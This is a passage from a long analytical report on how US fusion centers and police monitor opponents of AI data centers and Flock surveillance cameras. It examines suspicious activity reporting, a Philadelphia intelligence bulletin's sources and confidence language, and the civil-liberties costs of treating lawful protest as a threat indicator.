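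Lubrano calls the extremists a fringe movement that is unlikely to threaten society's existence, and he advises governments that "proportionate intelligence and law enforcement" should be enough for now. After the disclosures, he told WIRED that violence should not become "an excuse to securitize AI and emerging technologies," meaning to treat the whole subject as a security matter and so silence critics. The circulation of the invitation suggests official interest in his research, but it doesn't show who attended the lecture or whether they took his advice about restraint as seriously as his warning about extremists.

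### The environmental precedent

The FBI has pursued a movement with similar fears before. Boguslaw told Hedges that environmental extremism was the bureau's highest domestic terrorism priority before September 2001. The best-known official statement to that effect is from 2005, when John Lewis, a senior FBI counterterrorism official, called eco-terrorism and the animal-rights movement the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Boguslaw may be wrong about the earlier ranking, but his comparison is sound because the bureau was already treating arson by the Earth Liberation Front as terrorism before 2001.

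The arsonists had done serious damage by then, so the FBI had a much better reason for a category than the few attacks linked to AI provide today. But officials also applied the category to people who had not set fires. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism cases, and that people were placed on a watchlist as a result.

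DHS analysts made a similar mistake in January 2009, when they predicted that left-wing extremists would carry out more cyber attacks over the next decade. In *Leftwing Extremists Likely to Increase Use of Cyber Attacks*, they conceded that the government had no crime data on such attacks. They defined left-wing extremists as people who take up radical ideas from anarchism, environmentalism or the campaign for animal rights and are "often willing to violate the law." Because of the word "often," a person could fit the definition without being willing to break any law. An appendix named the Ruckus Society, which trains activists in nonviolent protest, as an anarchist extremist group.

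Later analysts flagged opinions as well as people and groups. In a 2023 report on vandalism by opponents of "Cop City," a police training center near Atlanta, DHS attributed the damage to anarchist and environmental violent extremism. It put a bomb symbol beside incidents in which activists had apparently squirted superglue into card readers. According to Drilled, an environmental news outlet, DHS also described criticism of environmental harm as a domestic violent extremist "narrative," though millions of peaceful people make the same criticism. DHS could describe the views of data center opponents the same way, since they too complain about water and pollution.

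### Whether one label makes sense

Supporters of a single label can argue that the older categories hide a pattern. If police file an anarchist arson under one heading, an eco-fascist's attack on a power line under another and the firebombing of an AI executive's home under a third, nobody may notice that all three attackers targeted technology. Lubrano thinks hostility to technology could bring together extremists who would otherwise be enemies. Kaczynski's writings already appeal to all three of the groups Lubrano studies.

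A new label can also describe something that was already happening. Just Security defended the nihilism label on these grounds, citing a University of Nebraska Omaha review that found more than two dozen arrests in recent years that would have fit it. A similar review of anti-technology cases would be a good test of the NYPD's term. So far the American evidence is a handful of incidents with uncertain or mixed motives.

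The targets also overlap less than the argument suggests. Lubrano himself writes that anarchists tend to avoid killing and concentrate on infrastructure, research centers and technology companies, while eco-extremists favor indiscriminate violence and eco-fascists attack non-white people. His example of recent eco-fascist violence is the 2019 El Paso shooting, in which a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart, an attack that guards at a data center would not have prevented.

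Broad categories can mislead analysts even when every case in them involves violence. The threat analyst Bennett Clifford argues in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (2026) that the nihilism label covers too wide a range of behavior to be useful. *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (German, Levinson-Waldman and Mueller-Hsia, 2022) similarly objects that the abortion category groups abortion-rights activists with anti-abortion militants, although only the militants have a history of deadly violence. The anti-tech label likewise covers both a local dispute over a building and a wish to end industrial civilization, and police would need to look for different people in each case.

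The label also takes its name from an opinion that many people hold in a mild form. Boguslaw told Hedges that the new categories could include "a senior citizen" who opposes a data center at a council meeting. Such a person may have no objection to technology in general, and the NYPD's term does not cover them if analysts take the word "violent" seriously. But the environmental cases show how easily officials can shift their attention from a crime to the opinions associated with it.

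The best argument for a common label is that people with different beliefs may attack the same places, which is a reason to sort attacks by target. Police could count threats and attacks against data centers, laboratories and technology executives, whatever the attackers believed. They would still notice a rise in violence and would have no reason to include someone who had only spoken at a zoning hearing.

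## How fusion centers collect and circulate reports on AI and data center opponents

A remark at a county meeting can reach police officers several states away, usually through fusion centers. Someone reports a person or a post to the police, or an analyst finds it online, and an officer or analyst writes a report. Another analyst may use the report in a bulletin, which the center sends to other agencies. A local officer then reads the bulletin and decides what to do. The documents WIRED collected show parts of this process, but no published passage follows one data center opponent through all of it.

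In a hypothetical case, a woman in Loudoun County, Virginia, photographs the diesel generators behind a data center to show county officials how close they are to her house. A guard sees her and calls the police.

### Who runs and pays for the centers

The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center could soon take an interest in her photograph. The center serves Arlington, Fairfax and Loudoun counties and more than a dozen other places, according to the Fairfax County Police Department's public page, *Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center*. Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Fairfax County police run the center jointly with the Virginia State Police and 20 local, state and federal agencies, according to the department's *NVRIC Achieves Intelligence Excellence; Named Fusion Center of the Year* (2024).

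The Brennan Center reported in 2022 that the centers include police, federal staff, emergency managers, public health officials, the National Guard and sometimes employees of private companies. Federal grants covered about a third of the centers' costs in 2017, the latest year for which DHS had published figures, and state and local budgets paid for most of the rest.

Fusion centers receive federal money, but the Brennan Center found that no federal body accepts responsibility for overseeing the network. The agency that hosts a center manages it from day to day. Congress never passed a single law that established the network or defined its mission. Most centers first focused on terrorism, then expanded to "all crimes" and later "all hazards," partly to attract agencies that saw little terrorism in their area. In a 2017 DHS survey, 94 percent of centers named counterterrorism among their top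 five priorities, but only 16 percent of their analysts specialized in it.

### What counts as suspicious

The officer who answers the guard's call must decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). DHS defines suspicious activity as behavior "reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning related to terrorism or other criminal activity." The Virginia Fusion Center, a separate state office, gives the public a looser definition: any behavior that "could indicate" terrorism or a related crime. People who follow it will report many things that do not meet the DHS definition.

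Officials designed several checks to deal with this. In the sequence described by Nextgov's *ODNI releases standards for suspicious-activity reporting* (2008), the officer first gathers more facts, perhaps by interviewing the woman, and looks her up in driver records or the terrorist watch list. The officer's agency stores the report in its own files, and an analyst then compares it with federal guidance. Training slides from the Nationwide SAR Initiative (2018), the federal program that connects these reports, tell analysts to interpret behavior in context. Reports that pass go into a national database or eGuardian, the FBI's system for sharing possible terrorist threats.

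A report about a woman who explains that she lives next door should be dropped at this stage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2009) also told agencies not to report activity protected by the First Amendment unless specific facts supported a suspicion of terrorism-related crime.

One of the disclosed reports contains the Northern Virginia center's list of suspicious behavior. According to The New American, the list includes photography, observation or surveillance, "testing/probing of security," attempted intrusion and an "expressed/implied threat." WIRED called these activities vaguely defined, but they closely match headings in the Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples*, which defines them.

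Some of the definitions are fairly strict. Guidance from the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), DHS and FBI (2022) defines an expressed or implied threat as a threat to commit a crime that will kill or injure someone. A promise to vote the county supervisors out of office does not meet that definition. The national list also treats threats and attempted intrusion as criminal, but treats photography, observation and probing as activities that may be innocent and require more information.

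The definitions of suspicious photography and observation leave much more to an officer's judgment. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Catagories*, a handout on a fire department's website, defines suspicious photography as taking pictures in a way that would arouse suspicion "in a reasonable person," such as pictures of fences, security cameras or rarely used entrances. It defines suspicious observation as unusual interest in a building beyond "mere casual or professional" interest, such as an engineer's. A neighbor campaigning against a data center could fit that definition, because their interest is neither casual nor professional.

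The following hypothetical examples show why the Northern Virginia indicators can describe both preparations for an attack and an ordinary local campaign.

| Indicator | A person planning an attack | A person opposing the project |
|---|---|---|
| Photography | Records cameras, fences and side doors | Photographs generators for a hearing, with the fence in the frame |
| Observation | Learns when the guards change shifts | Counts trucks or measures noise at night |
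| Probing of security | Tests how quickly guards respond | Walks up to the gate to ask what is being built |
| Attempted intrusion | Tries to get through the fence | Follows a creek onto company land to sample the water |
| Expressed or implied threat | Hints at a coming attack | Tells a meeting that the town will stop the project "whatever it takes" |

Attackers and campaigners both want to know where a data center gets its power, when it is busy and what lies behind the fence. Cases are clearest when the person has already done something wrong. The Nationwide SAR Initiative's 2018 list includes the example of a man who got past the security perimeter of a hydroelectric dam at 1:30 a.m. and photographed himself there.

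Police also have trouble picking out a rare threat from many reports. Suppose 10,000 people photograph data centers in a year and one of them is planning an attack. If guards report everyone, 9,999 of the reports will be about harmless people. If guards correctly dismiss 95 percent of the harmless photographers, they will still send in about 500 reports about harmless people, along with the one about the attacker. The photographs may not show which report that is.

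People have complained about such reports for years. In the 2014 complaint in *Gill et al v. Department of Justice et al*, plaintiff James Prigoff, a photographer of public art, said FBI agents came to his home in California after he tried to photograph a famous painted gas tank in Boston. The complaint also said a report could stay in federal databases for up to 30 years even if the FBI found no link to terrorism.

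### The case for and against suspicious activity reports

Supporters argue that minor observations can matter when analysts combine them. In *NSI Overview* (2012), the Nationwide SAR Initiative wrote that an apparently insignificant act may become "an essential element" in preventing a crime once police connect it with similar acts. One person photographing an electrical substation is probably harmless. If the same car appears outside substations in three counties, police have a good reason to find out who owns it, but no single county's officers would see the pattern. The 2001 attacks made this argument much more persuasive, because a Maryland trooper had stopped one of the hijackers for speeding two days earlier and had no reason to detain him.

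Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that the reports are "incredibly unreliable" and often describe vague or innocent behavior. In his view, permissive standards and a large volume of reports let officers apply their own biases and "see what they want to see in the facts." An officer who already thinks data center opponents are dangerous may find the woman's photographs more alarming than a tourist's.

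The official argument assumes that analysts can recognize a pattern among the reports, which becomes harder as harmless reports accumulate. The argument is also stronger for reports of repeated visits to substations than for reports of opinions, since thousands of unconnected people in different counties can dislike data centers.

Official results don't settle the dispute. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2013) that investigators were using the reports more, but that the program's managers were not measuring what the reports achieved. Northern Virginia's center processed 1,130 tips and leads in about a year, according to its 2024 award announcement. The announcement does not include how many concerned a crime or led to an arrest.

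Two Fairfax County police units looked into more than 800 threat cases in 2025, but the county's police chief said the threats were typically not crimes, according to WTOP's *How Fairfax Co. police unit investigating threats helps de-escalate situations* (2026). The cases covered threats to public officials and other residents, so they provide little information about data centers. They do show that police in the area consider early attention to noncriminal behavior part of their job. Such attention can be humane when it gets help to someone in crisis, but it is much harder to justify when the behavior is political.

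### Meetings, protests and possible attackers

Analysts at a center can also write about an event or a post without a suspicious activity report, by reading meeting agendas or searching social media. This is called open-source intelligence. Most of the disclosed material about lawful opposition seems to have come from it, so the checks designed for suspicious activity reports may never have applied to that material.

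In the WIRED documents, analysts recorded budget meetings in Arlington and Fairfax County because residents were using them to oppose data center construction, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Gizmodo reports that several fusion centers tracked such meetings and town halls.

The Northern Virginia center's daily reports tell police commanders and partner agencies about upcoming events, so a crowded budget meeting could appear in them for the same reason as a parade. The complete entries, which do not appear to be public, would show whether analysts were planning for a crowd or paying attention to what people said. An entry that gives only the time, place and expected turnout is useful and fairly harmless, but one that adds who opposes the data center, and why, puts residents' political opinions into an intelligence system that also contains reports of crimes.

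Other reports covered Tesla Takedown protests and events organized by groups such as Eject Elbit. Tesla Takedown held demonstrations outside Tesla showrooms in 2025 over Elon Musk's role in the Trump administration. Eject Elbit campaigns against Elbit Systems, an Israeli weapons maker. Neither campaign is mainly about AI or data centers. People set fire to Tesla vehicles and showrooms that year, so police had good reason to watch the showrooms, but Tesla Takedown's organizers had called for peaceful protests. The coverage does not show whether analysts distinguished the arsonists from the demonstrators.

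The Western Pennsylvania fusion center warned that foreign governments, criminal groups, and "homegrown violent extremists or environmental extremists" might target data centers, according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026). The FBI and DHS use "homegrown violent extremist" for someone in the United States inspired by a foreign terrorist group. The fusion center's analysts also worried that attackers might use the data centers' computers to mine cryptocurrency, or use front companies to get access to American data.

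That list does not include local residents, and several of its warnings concern hacking or espionage rather than protest, so it is poor evidence that police regard critics of AI as terrorists. It is also of little use to a patrol officer, because it includes almost everyone who might attack an important building and the quoted passages give no reason to think that any of them has chosen a target in Western Pennsylvania.

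SOFX reports that Northern Virginia's analysts made the more serious claim that anti-government extremists had already carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centers and other infrastructure. This could refer to Seth Pendley's 2021 bomb plot, but the published passages do not identify a case. If the analysts knew of a newer plot, it would be the best justification for monitoring in any of the disclosed documents, though it would still concern people planning violence against the government, not residents angry about noise.

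### How bulletins travel

After an analyst writes a bulletin, the center can email it or post it on one of the secure websites that police across the country use. One of these, the FBI's Law Enforcement Online, had almost 60,000 active users in 2012, according to the Brennan Center. The Philadelphia bulletin circulated through the national network in December 2025, though it mainly concerned sites around one city.

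Bulletins about opponents of Flock, the license plate reader company, are the clearest evidence of how widely such documents circulate. In August 2026, 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* described warnings written in Colorado, Wisconsin, Florida and New Jersey. The news site obtained them all from New Mexico's fusion center through a public records request. The Wisconsin warning had reached New Mexico through a center in northeast Florida. The New Jersey warning had gone to a national working group on plate readers and to other state fusion centers.

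Analysts at a police intelligence center in the Houston area had earlier warned about HaveIBeenFlocked.com, which publishes records of police searches in Flock's system. In December 2025 someone at the FBI forwarded the warning with a "Bottom Line" summary, which said the site "poses a significant officer safety risk" because suspects might find out about investigations and retaliate. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* found that the Houston analysts had offered no evidence that people were using the site for this, which readers of the short FBI email would have had little reason to suspect.

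Fusion centers can also remove caveats deliberately. During the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the FBI reported a source's warning that "Antifa" might attack the National Guard with a car bomb. The Brennan Center found that Minnesota's fusion center rewrote the report and removed the FBI analyst's expressions of doubt. No such attack took place. Officers who received only Minnesota's version could not have known that it made the threat look more certain than the FBI's report had.

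Bulletins reach officers who cannot easily check them. In the documents that 404 Media obtained, analysts sometimes recommended concrete actions, such as increasing patrols near cameras, but elsewhere only asked officers to stay vigilant around "suspicious activity." An officer who has read such a vague warning may be more likely to file another report after meeting a person with a camera, and an analyst could then cite that report as a sign that the threat is growing.

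### The Flock bulletins

These bulletins cover opponents of a different technology, Flock's cameras, which record passing cars so that police can search for a vehicle. Analysts again put crimes and lawful political activity in the same documents. DeFlock, a volunteer project that Will Freeman founded in 2024, maps the cameras and encourages people to ask local governments to cancel their contracts with Flock.

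404 Media counted a few dozen cases of people destroying, disabling or cutting down cameras, and the North Florida fusion center listed seven in Florida. Colorado's analysts wrote that some vandals had used DeFlock's map to find cameras, and that one man was posting daily videos of himself disabling them. Police thus had better evidence of a crime trend involving cameras than they have for data centers, and a warning about the vandals' methods and locations would have been ordinary police work.

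But the same North Florida bulletin noted that 11 cities in the state had signed up for DeFlock's week of action in August, which consisted mainly of public meetings, marches and information sessions. In an earlier bulletin that Boguslaw published, analysts accused the DeFlock movement of encouraging people to destroy cameras. Freeman denied this and said some of the activity came from accounts using DeFlock's name without permission. He said public pressure had ended more than 100 contracts. Colorado's analysts also mentioned a neo-Nazi group that had tried to recruit people to sabotage cameras, but said it had "lost traction."

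OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told people with concerns to raise them with their city council instead of vandalizing cameras. An intelligence center advised police to look for suspicious behavior among people who did so in Costa Mesa, California.

The Costa Mesa council was due to vote on its Flock contract on 21 July 2026. Dozens of residents had gone to city hall the month before to ask the council to cancel it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa could end license plate reader contract amid concerns of misuse* (2026). Many feared that the data would help federal agents find immigrants. A former city police officer had also used the cameras to track his wife and an ex-girlfriend, and over it he lost his job and was sentenced to probation.

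Before the vote, the Orange County Intelligence Assessment Center circulated a six-page bulletin about council meetings on Flock. 404 Media obtained the bulletin and reported on it in October. The center told police that extremists might see such meetings as "a desirable target," but that it had found "no specific and credible threats" and no public information that extremists were involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026).

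They listed signs of suspicious activity, including unattended bags, "excessive clothing," loitering and "unusual questions or behavior." They also described possible risks to public safety. Some were practical, such as crowds too large for the room, long lines and traffic, which Cybernews' *Police warned to watch people opposing Flock cameras at public meetings* also mentions. Others were common in heated debates, such as coordinated chanting, attention on social media and speakers who refuse to give up the podium when their time runs out.

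Police need to prepare for a crowded and angry meeting. The free speech group FIRE accepts this in *When police treat free speech as suspicious activity* (2026), and notes that violence against speakers also threatens free speech. It objects to police watching for unusual questions or strong emotion, because residents who know about it may keep quiet and an officer may take the bulletin as permission to act against critics. A bag left under a chair is worth checking whoever owns it, but police have no obvious way to tell from an unusual question whether the speaker is dangerous.

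The center's analysts also wrote that the Los Angeles police department's decision to drop Flock could increase turnout and "place additional public pressure on City Council members" elsewhere to do the same. Councils hold public meetings so that residents can put pressure on them. Police also had an interest in the outcome because they use the cameras, and Costa Mesa residents were complaining that their department would not release its search records. The analysts could have been making an honest attempt to plan for crowds, but people trying to take a tool away from the police have good reason to want someone else to review the bulletin.

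In the bulletin, the center said it reports on protected activities only for operational planning, to keep demonstrators and the public safe. That purpose would justify planning for seating and traffic, but not forecasting how a neighboring city's decision will affect a council's vote. Bot Mutiny notes that 404 Media did not report police acting on the document at any meeting. 404 Media has separately reported that police arrested two people at a council meeting about Flock in Springfield, Missouri, but nothing published connects those arrests to a fusion center.

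### The centers' record

In 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most thorough outside review of the centers' contribution to counterterrorism. Its investigators read 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS staff at the centers had prepared over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS reviewers had blocked nearly a third of the drafts, usually because they contained nothing useful or might have violated rules on privacy and civil liberties. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. DHS estimated that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers, a wide range that suggests it did not know the actual amount.

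DHS called the findings outdated and inaccurate. It also reasonably objected to their scope, because the investigators focused on what the centers sent to Washington and not on the help they gave local police. The findings are now 14 years old. But the blocked drafts show that reviewers inside DHS were rejecting many of the reports, so the criticism did not depend on outside activists' opinions.

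The Brennan Center reached a similar conclusion a decade later. It found little sign that the fusion centers had meaningfully helped federal counterterrorism and no evidence that they had done much to solve serious crime. The Brennan Center wrote its report to argue for reform and emphasizes failures, but many of its examples come from the fusion centers' own leaked documents. Analysts in Austin, Texas, wrote intelligence reports on a Juneteenth celebration and candlelight vigils for victims of police violence. Maine's center passed on a federal warning, drawn from a far-right social media account, about piles of bricks supposedly left for rioters.

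Oregon's center is a closer parallel to the data center cases. Opponents of Jordan Cove, a proposed gas pipeline and export terminal, say in a lawsuit that the center helped monitor them for years. In one email, a sheriff's office told the center that it had tracked attendance at a rally "as promised," despite a "lack of criminal nexus." Analysts also filed reports on people who interrupted a chamber of commerce meeting in 2018 to criticize the chamber for taking an oil company's money.

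A leaked 2009 threat assessment from Virginia's fusion center described colleges as "nodes of radicalization." Graham reports in *Subcommittee blocks Fusion Center expansion* that the American Civil Liberties Union cited the assessment in its campaign against a bill that would have let the center collect data on ordinary crimes, and that lawmakers then rejected the bill. Elected officials can restrain a center when they know what it has written, but finding out usually requires a leak or a records request.

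The Intercept compares the Philadelphia bulletin with a 2010 scandal in Pennsylvania. The state's homeland security office had paid a private firm to write reports on groups that included opponents of fracking, a method of extracting natural gas. Governor Ed Rendell apologized for the reports and ended the contract, and the head of the office resigned. The state police commissioner told legislators that the reports were as unreliable as a supermarket tabloid and had wasted officers' time.

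No fusion center wrote those reports, so the scandal is weaker evidence about the centers than about the kind of work they do. But the subject is very similar, because officials responsible for preventing terrorism collected information about people who opposed an industrial development near their homes and shared some of it with the companies involved. The police commissioner's testimony also shows that some of the strongest objections to such intelligence can come from the officers who have to use it.

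### Plots the centers helped to stop

Supporters' best-known example of a fusion center's usefulness is the 2009 plot by Najibullah Zazi to bomb the New York subway. DHS credited Colorado's fusion center with helping the investigation. Its staff did assist, but the FBI was already following Zazi because of intelligence from overseas. Fairfax police say their threat assessment unit, which works with the Northern Virginia center, had resolved "several" of more than 400 cases without incident by 2024. They did not give enough detail to judge how dangerous the people involved were.

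A better example of a useful warning came before the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021. Staff at Washington's fusion center saw posts by people who said they would bring weapons to the city and occupy the Capitol. The center's head, Donell Harvin, alerted other agencies, and the head of the Northern California center organized a national call about the danger. Officials failed to act on the warnings in time. The episode shows that analysts can find a real threat in public posts. These posts were worth reporting because they gave a date and a target and discussed weapons.

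None of the published passages from the 2026 disclosures describes a fusion center helping to prevent an attack on a data center. The Pendley investigation began after a member of the public saw alarming posts on a militia forum and contacted the FBI directly.

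## The Philadelphia bulletin, from social media posts to a threat assessment

Philadelphia's Delaware Valley Intelligence Center also started from alarming posts when it wrote its bulletin in December 2025. In the Pendley case, the posts led the FBI to a man with a plan, but Philadelphia's analysts had no suspect and knew of no plot. They used the posts to forecast what extremists in general might do. They also listed signs that the danger was growing, most of which were lawful kinds of opposition. Of all the disclosed documents, the bulletin shows most fully how analysts get from online comments to a threat assessment.

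### Three pages in a longer document

The bulletin appears to date from 4 December 2025 and has no named author, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could ...* Only about three of its 13 pages concern data centers around Philadelphia. An agency in Oregon seems to have written the part that follows, so the whole may be a digest of items from several places, and Philadelphia's analysts may have contributed only the short item on data centers. That item went out through the national fusion center network. Its most obvious readers were the police forces responsible for the 16 or so data centers near the city and three more that developers had proposed.

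The analysts listed their sources as "online news articles, a journal article, and DHS open-source information reports." They listed no informants, interviews, crime reports or suspicious activity reports. They also didn't mention any search of social media by the center's staff, so DHS may have supplied some of the posts. Philadelphia's police have acknowledged less than The Intercept claimed when it wrote in a headline that they "admit" to tracking First Amendment activity. Sergeant Eric Gripp, the police spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officers at the center routinely analyze public information. He declined to discuss the bulletin or to say whether they were still monitoring discussion of data centers.

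From these sources the analysts concluded that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers and would "likely escalate" efforts to disable them. In the longer term they expected extremists to hack into data centers for information or money. The term "domestic violent extremist" fits this last forecast poorly, because someone who steals data to sell it is an ordinary criminal unless the money is for a cause.

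### The posts behind the forecast

One of the posts came from Philly Anti-Capitalist, a blog the analysts described as popular with "local anarchist extremist collectives." It called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI," a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* science fiction novels. The anonymous writer urged readers to "smash the screens that are brainwashing us" and ended by repeating the word "attack." A cartoon showed an old-fashioned computer struck by arrows. Anarchists have set fire to a data center site in France, so analysts have some reason to read anarchist blogs. But the writer complained about screens in general and did not name a data center or any other target.

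A local Facebook account shared a meme whose text described feeling "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure." According to the analysts, commenters on the post discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target." This is the only post in the published passages that concerns a particular building, so it deserved a closer look. But Berwick is nearly 100 miles from Philadelphia, and it is unclear whether "potential target" was the commenters' phrase or the analysts' summary. Complaining about Amazon's project beneath a joke about sabotage is not the same as proposing to attack it. The Intercept found other copies of the meme on Facebook and Instagram that did not concern a specific site.

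The analysts also cited a second meme and a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* quotes the meme, a Facebook post that adds explosives to a stock internet joke in which the writer claims to bring a certain "vibe" to a place. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the analysts had seen users discuss visiting data centers with explosives. If that refers to the meme, either the analysts or the newspaper's reporters took the joke literally.

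The most serious item came from a DHS report about an anonymous image board. One user asked how to disable an entire data center. Others offered suggestions and discussed how to avoid getting caught, which people who are only venting seldom do. Gizmodo, which mocks most of the bulletin, conceded that this thread would be harder to defend in court. No published information shows that any of the participants were in or near Philadelphia.

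The analysts' summary said that internet users had discussed tactics ranging from hoax threats to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Officials use those four words together as a standard category, so an analyst could write all four on the basis of a single suggestion involving a hazardous chemical. The image-board thread included such a suggestion, but no published passage describes anyone discussing nuclear material. A patrol officer who read only the summary could easily conclude that someone had discussed it.

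### What "likely" and "medium confidence" mean

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to federal intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55 percent, and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. The standards do not bind a city police department, and they exclude purely law enforcement information. But Philadelphia's analysts borrowed the terms when writing for readers who also receive federal reports, and they do not seem to have defined them differently.

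Confidence, unlike probability, describes how much analysts trust the basis for a judgment, including the number and quality of their sources and the soundness of their reasoning. A person who has examined a coin can be highly confident that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst who hears from one unreliable informant that an attack is coming might call the attack likely, but with low confidence. Readers often confuse the two, so ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

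ODNI's rules do not define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the most authoritative federal assessments, has usually defined them in its published estimates. Moderate (or medium) confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. Agencies have long disagreed over the exact criteria, and federal analysts have tended to choose the middle level by default.

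ODNI asks analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of whatever they predict, but "likely interested in targeting" gives a likelihood for interest rather than for an attack. If Philadelphia's analysts meant that some extremist somewhere would like to attack a data center, "likely" was too weak, because Seth Pendley had already tried and people on the image board were discussing it. If they meant that an extremist would probably attack one near Philadelphia, the published evidence falls far short of supporting the 55 percent minimum probability for "likely". They acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers in the area.

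The prediction that extremists would "likely escalate" is easier to check. There appears to have been no confirmed case since then of an opponent of AI sabotaging a US data center. The quoted passages contain no deadline, so the prediction could still come true. The analysts deserve some credit for expecting violence before the attacks of April 2026, although those attackers targeted people's homes.

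The Philadelphia bulletin assessed with "medium confidence" that data centers in the region could face physical or cyber threats. That is defensible if it means only that such threats are possible, but then it tells police very little. Medium confidence is too high for a forecast of local attacks, because anonymous posts, widely copied memes and a blog entry that named no target are the kind of fragmentary evidence that calls for low confidence. ODNI also expects analysts to consider other explanations, but no quoted passage discusses the obvious one, that most of these people were joking or venting.

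The center could have matched its assessment to the evidence by reporting only that some people online wanted to attack data centers, that a few had discussed how, and that it had no information that any of them planned to do so near Philadelphia. Police could have used that to decide whether to speak to the owners of local sites about their locks and cameras.

### Protests, boycotts and utility bills as warning signs

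ODNI encourages analysts to list developments that would change their judgments, so the presence of indicators in the bulletin is normal. The analysts chose four for the short term:

- more disruptive First Amendment activity against AI data centers
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centers
- extensive criticism of higher utility bills caused by data centers

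Only vandalism is plainly a crime. Calling for a boycott and complaining about a bill are ordinary political activity. "Disruptive" activity could mean an unlawful blockade or just a noisy march, but the analysts' phrase "First Amendment activity" suggests they had lawful protest in mind.

The two news organizations that covered the bulletin most closely read this passage differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer presented vandalism and protest as forms that local opposition might take, while The Intercept presented disruptive protest as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The Inquirer's milder reading has some support, because the list follows a prediction of "significant pushback" against the three proposed sites, and protests are a fair sign of more to come. But the analysts described these as indicators of "an increased threat" in an assessment about violent extremists, and most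 police officers would take that threat to be violence.

Criticism of utility bills is common in Pennsylvania. News From The States reported that one state legislator's office had received 504 emails about data centers in 2026, plus 182 that mentioned high electricity bills in connection with data centers. The statewide Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance has 41,000 members, according to Good Good Good's *Data center proposals keep coming to Pennsylvania*. Opposition has grown across the country since the analysts wrote the bulletin. Surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Policy Center found that the share of American adults who opposed building new data centers rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*.

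Philadelphia itself has seen more organized protest. On 14 September about a dozen groups, including the Clean Air Council, rallied at City Hall to demand a halt to new data centers, and they planned to attend that week's council meeting. FOX 29's *Philadelphia residents launch ‘No Data Centers in Philly’ campaign* reports that nobody had filed a formal proposal to build one in the city. Officials had said only that two sites had potential, according to WHYY's *Philly protesters demand city leaders prevent data center development* (2026).

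The center's indicators suggest that the threat increased considerably during 2026, but there is no sign of an attack on a data center in the region. So far, the indicators have tracked only how unpopular data centers are, though a few months without an attack prove little because such attacks are rare.

### How many harmless people the indicators describe

A calculation shows why such indicators are weak even if attackers do share them. **The numbers are invented and are not estimates.** Suppose that 100,000 people around Philadelphia publicly criticize data centers in a year, and that five of them will try to attack one. Assuming as many as five favors the police's case, given how few such attacks have happened in the whole country. Before anyone applies an indicator, there are about 20,000 harmless critics for every attacker.

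| What the person does (illustrative) | Harmless critics who do it | Attackers who do it | Harmless critics per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about utility bills | 40,000 (40%) | 4 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Calls for a boycott or protest | 10,000 (10%) | 4 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Posts a violent joke or slogan | 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 5 | About 330 |
| Names a site and describes preparing to attack it | 10 (0.01%) | 2 of 5 | 5 |

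In this example, 80 percent of attackers complain about their bills, compared with 40 percent of other critics. A complaint is therefore statistical evidence that a critic is an attacker, and it doubles the odds from 1:20,000 to 1:10,000. Spending an hour on each person who complained would take one officer about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, and the officer might still not recognize the four attackers among them.

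Searching for evidence of preparation narrows the list to a dozen people, few enough for detectives to investigate. But it misses three of the five attackers, and supporters of broader monitoring can fairly ask what police should do about those three. A search for complaints about bills would find most of them, but it would also flag 40,000 other people. Better locks, guards and tips from relatives offer more protection against an attacker who never announces a plan.

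The analysts probably didn't mean that police should investigate everyone who complains about a utility bill, because the indicators describe activity across the region rather than individual suspects. But the indicators are also a poor measure of danger across the region. Suppose an electricity company raises its prices and the number of people blaming data centers doubles to 80,000. The number of attackers could still be five, but police relying on the indicator would think the danger had grown.

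### The police defense and Paul Hetznecker's criticism

Gripp defended fusion center assessments in general in a statement that The Intercept added to its article after publication. He said that they help police and other officials understand emerging threats, and that they provide "situational awareness" without treating lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. He added that the center respects people's right to express opinions and engage in peaceful advocacy.

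Situational awareness means knowing what is going on around you. ITACG's *Intelligence Guide for First Responders* (2011), a handbook prepared by a group of local emergency workers and federal analysts, lists it and warning of potential threats as separate things that intelligence can provide. A notice that several hundred people will rally at City Hall on Monday would provide situational awareness. Philadelphia's analysts also predicted that extremists would escalate, so Gripp's description covers only part of what they did.

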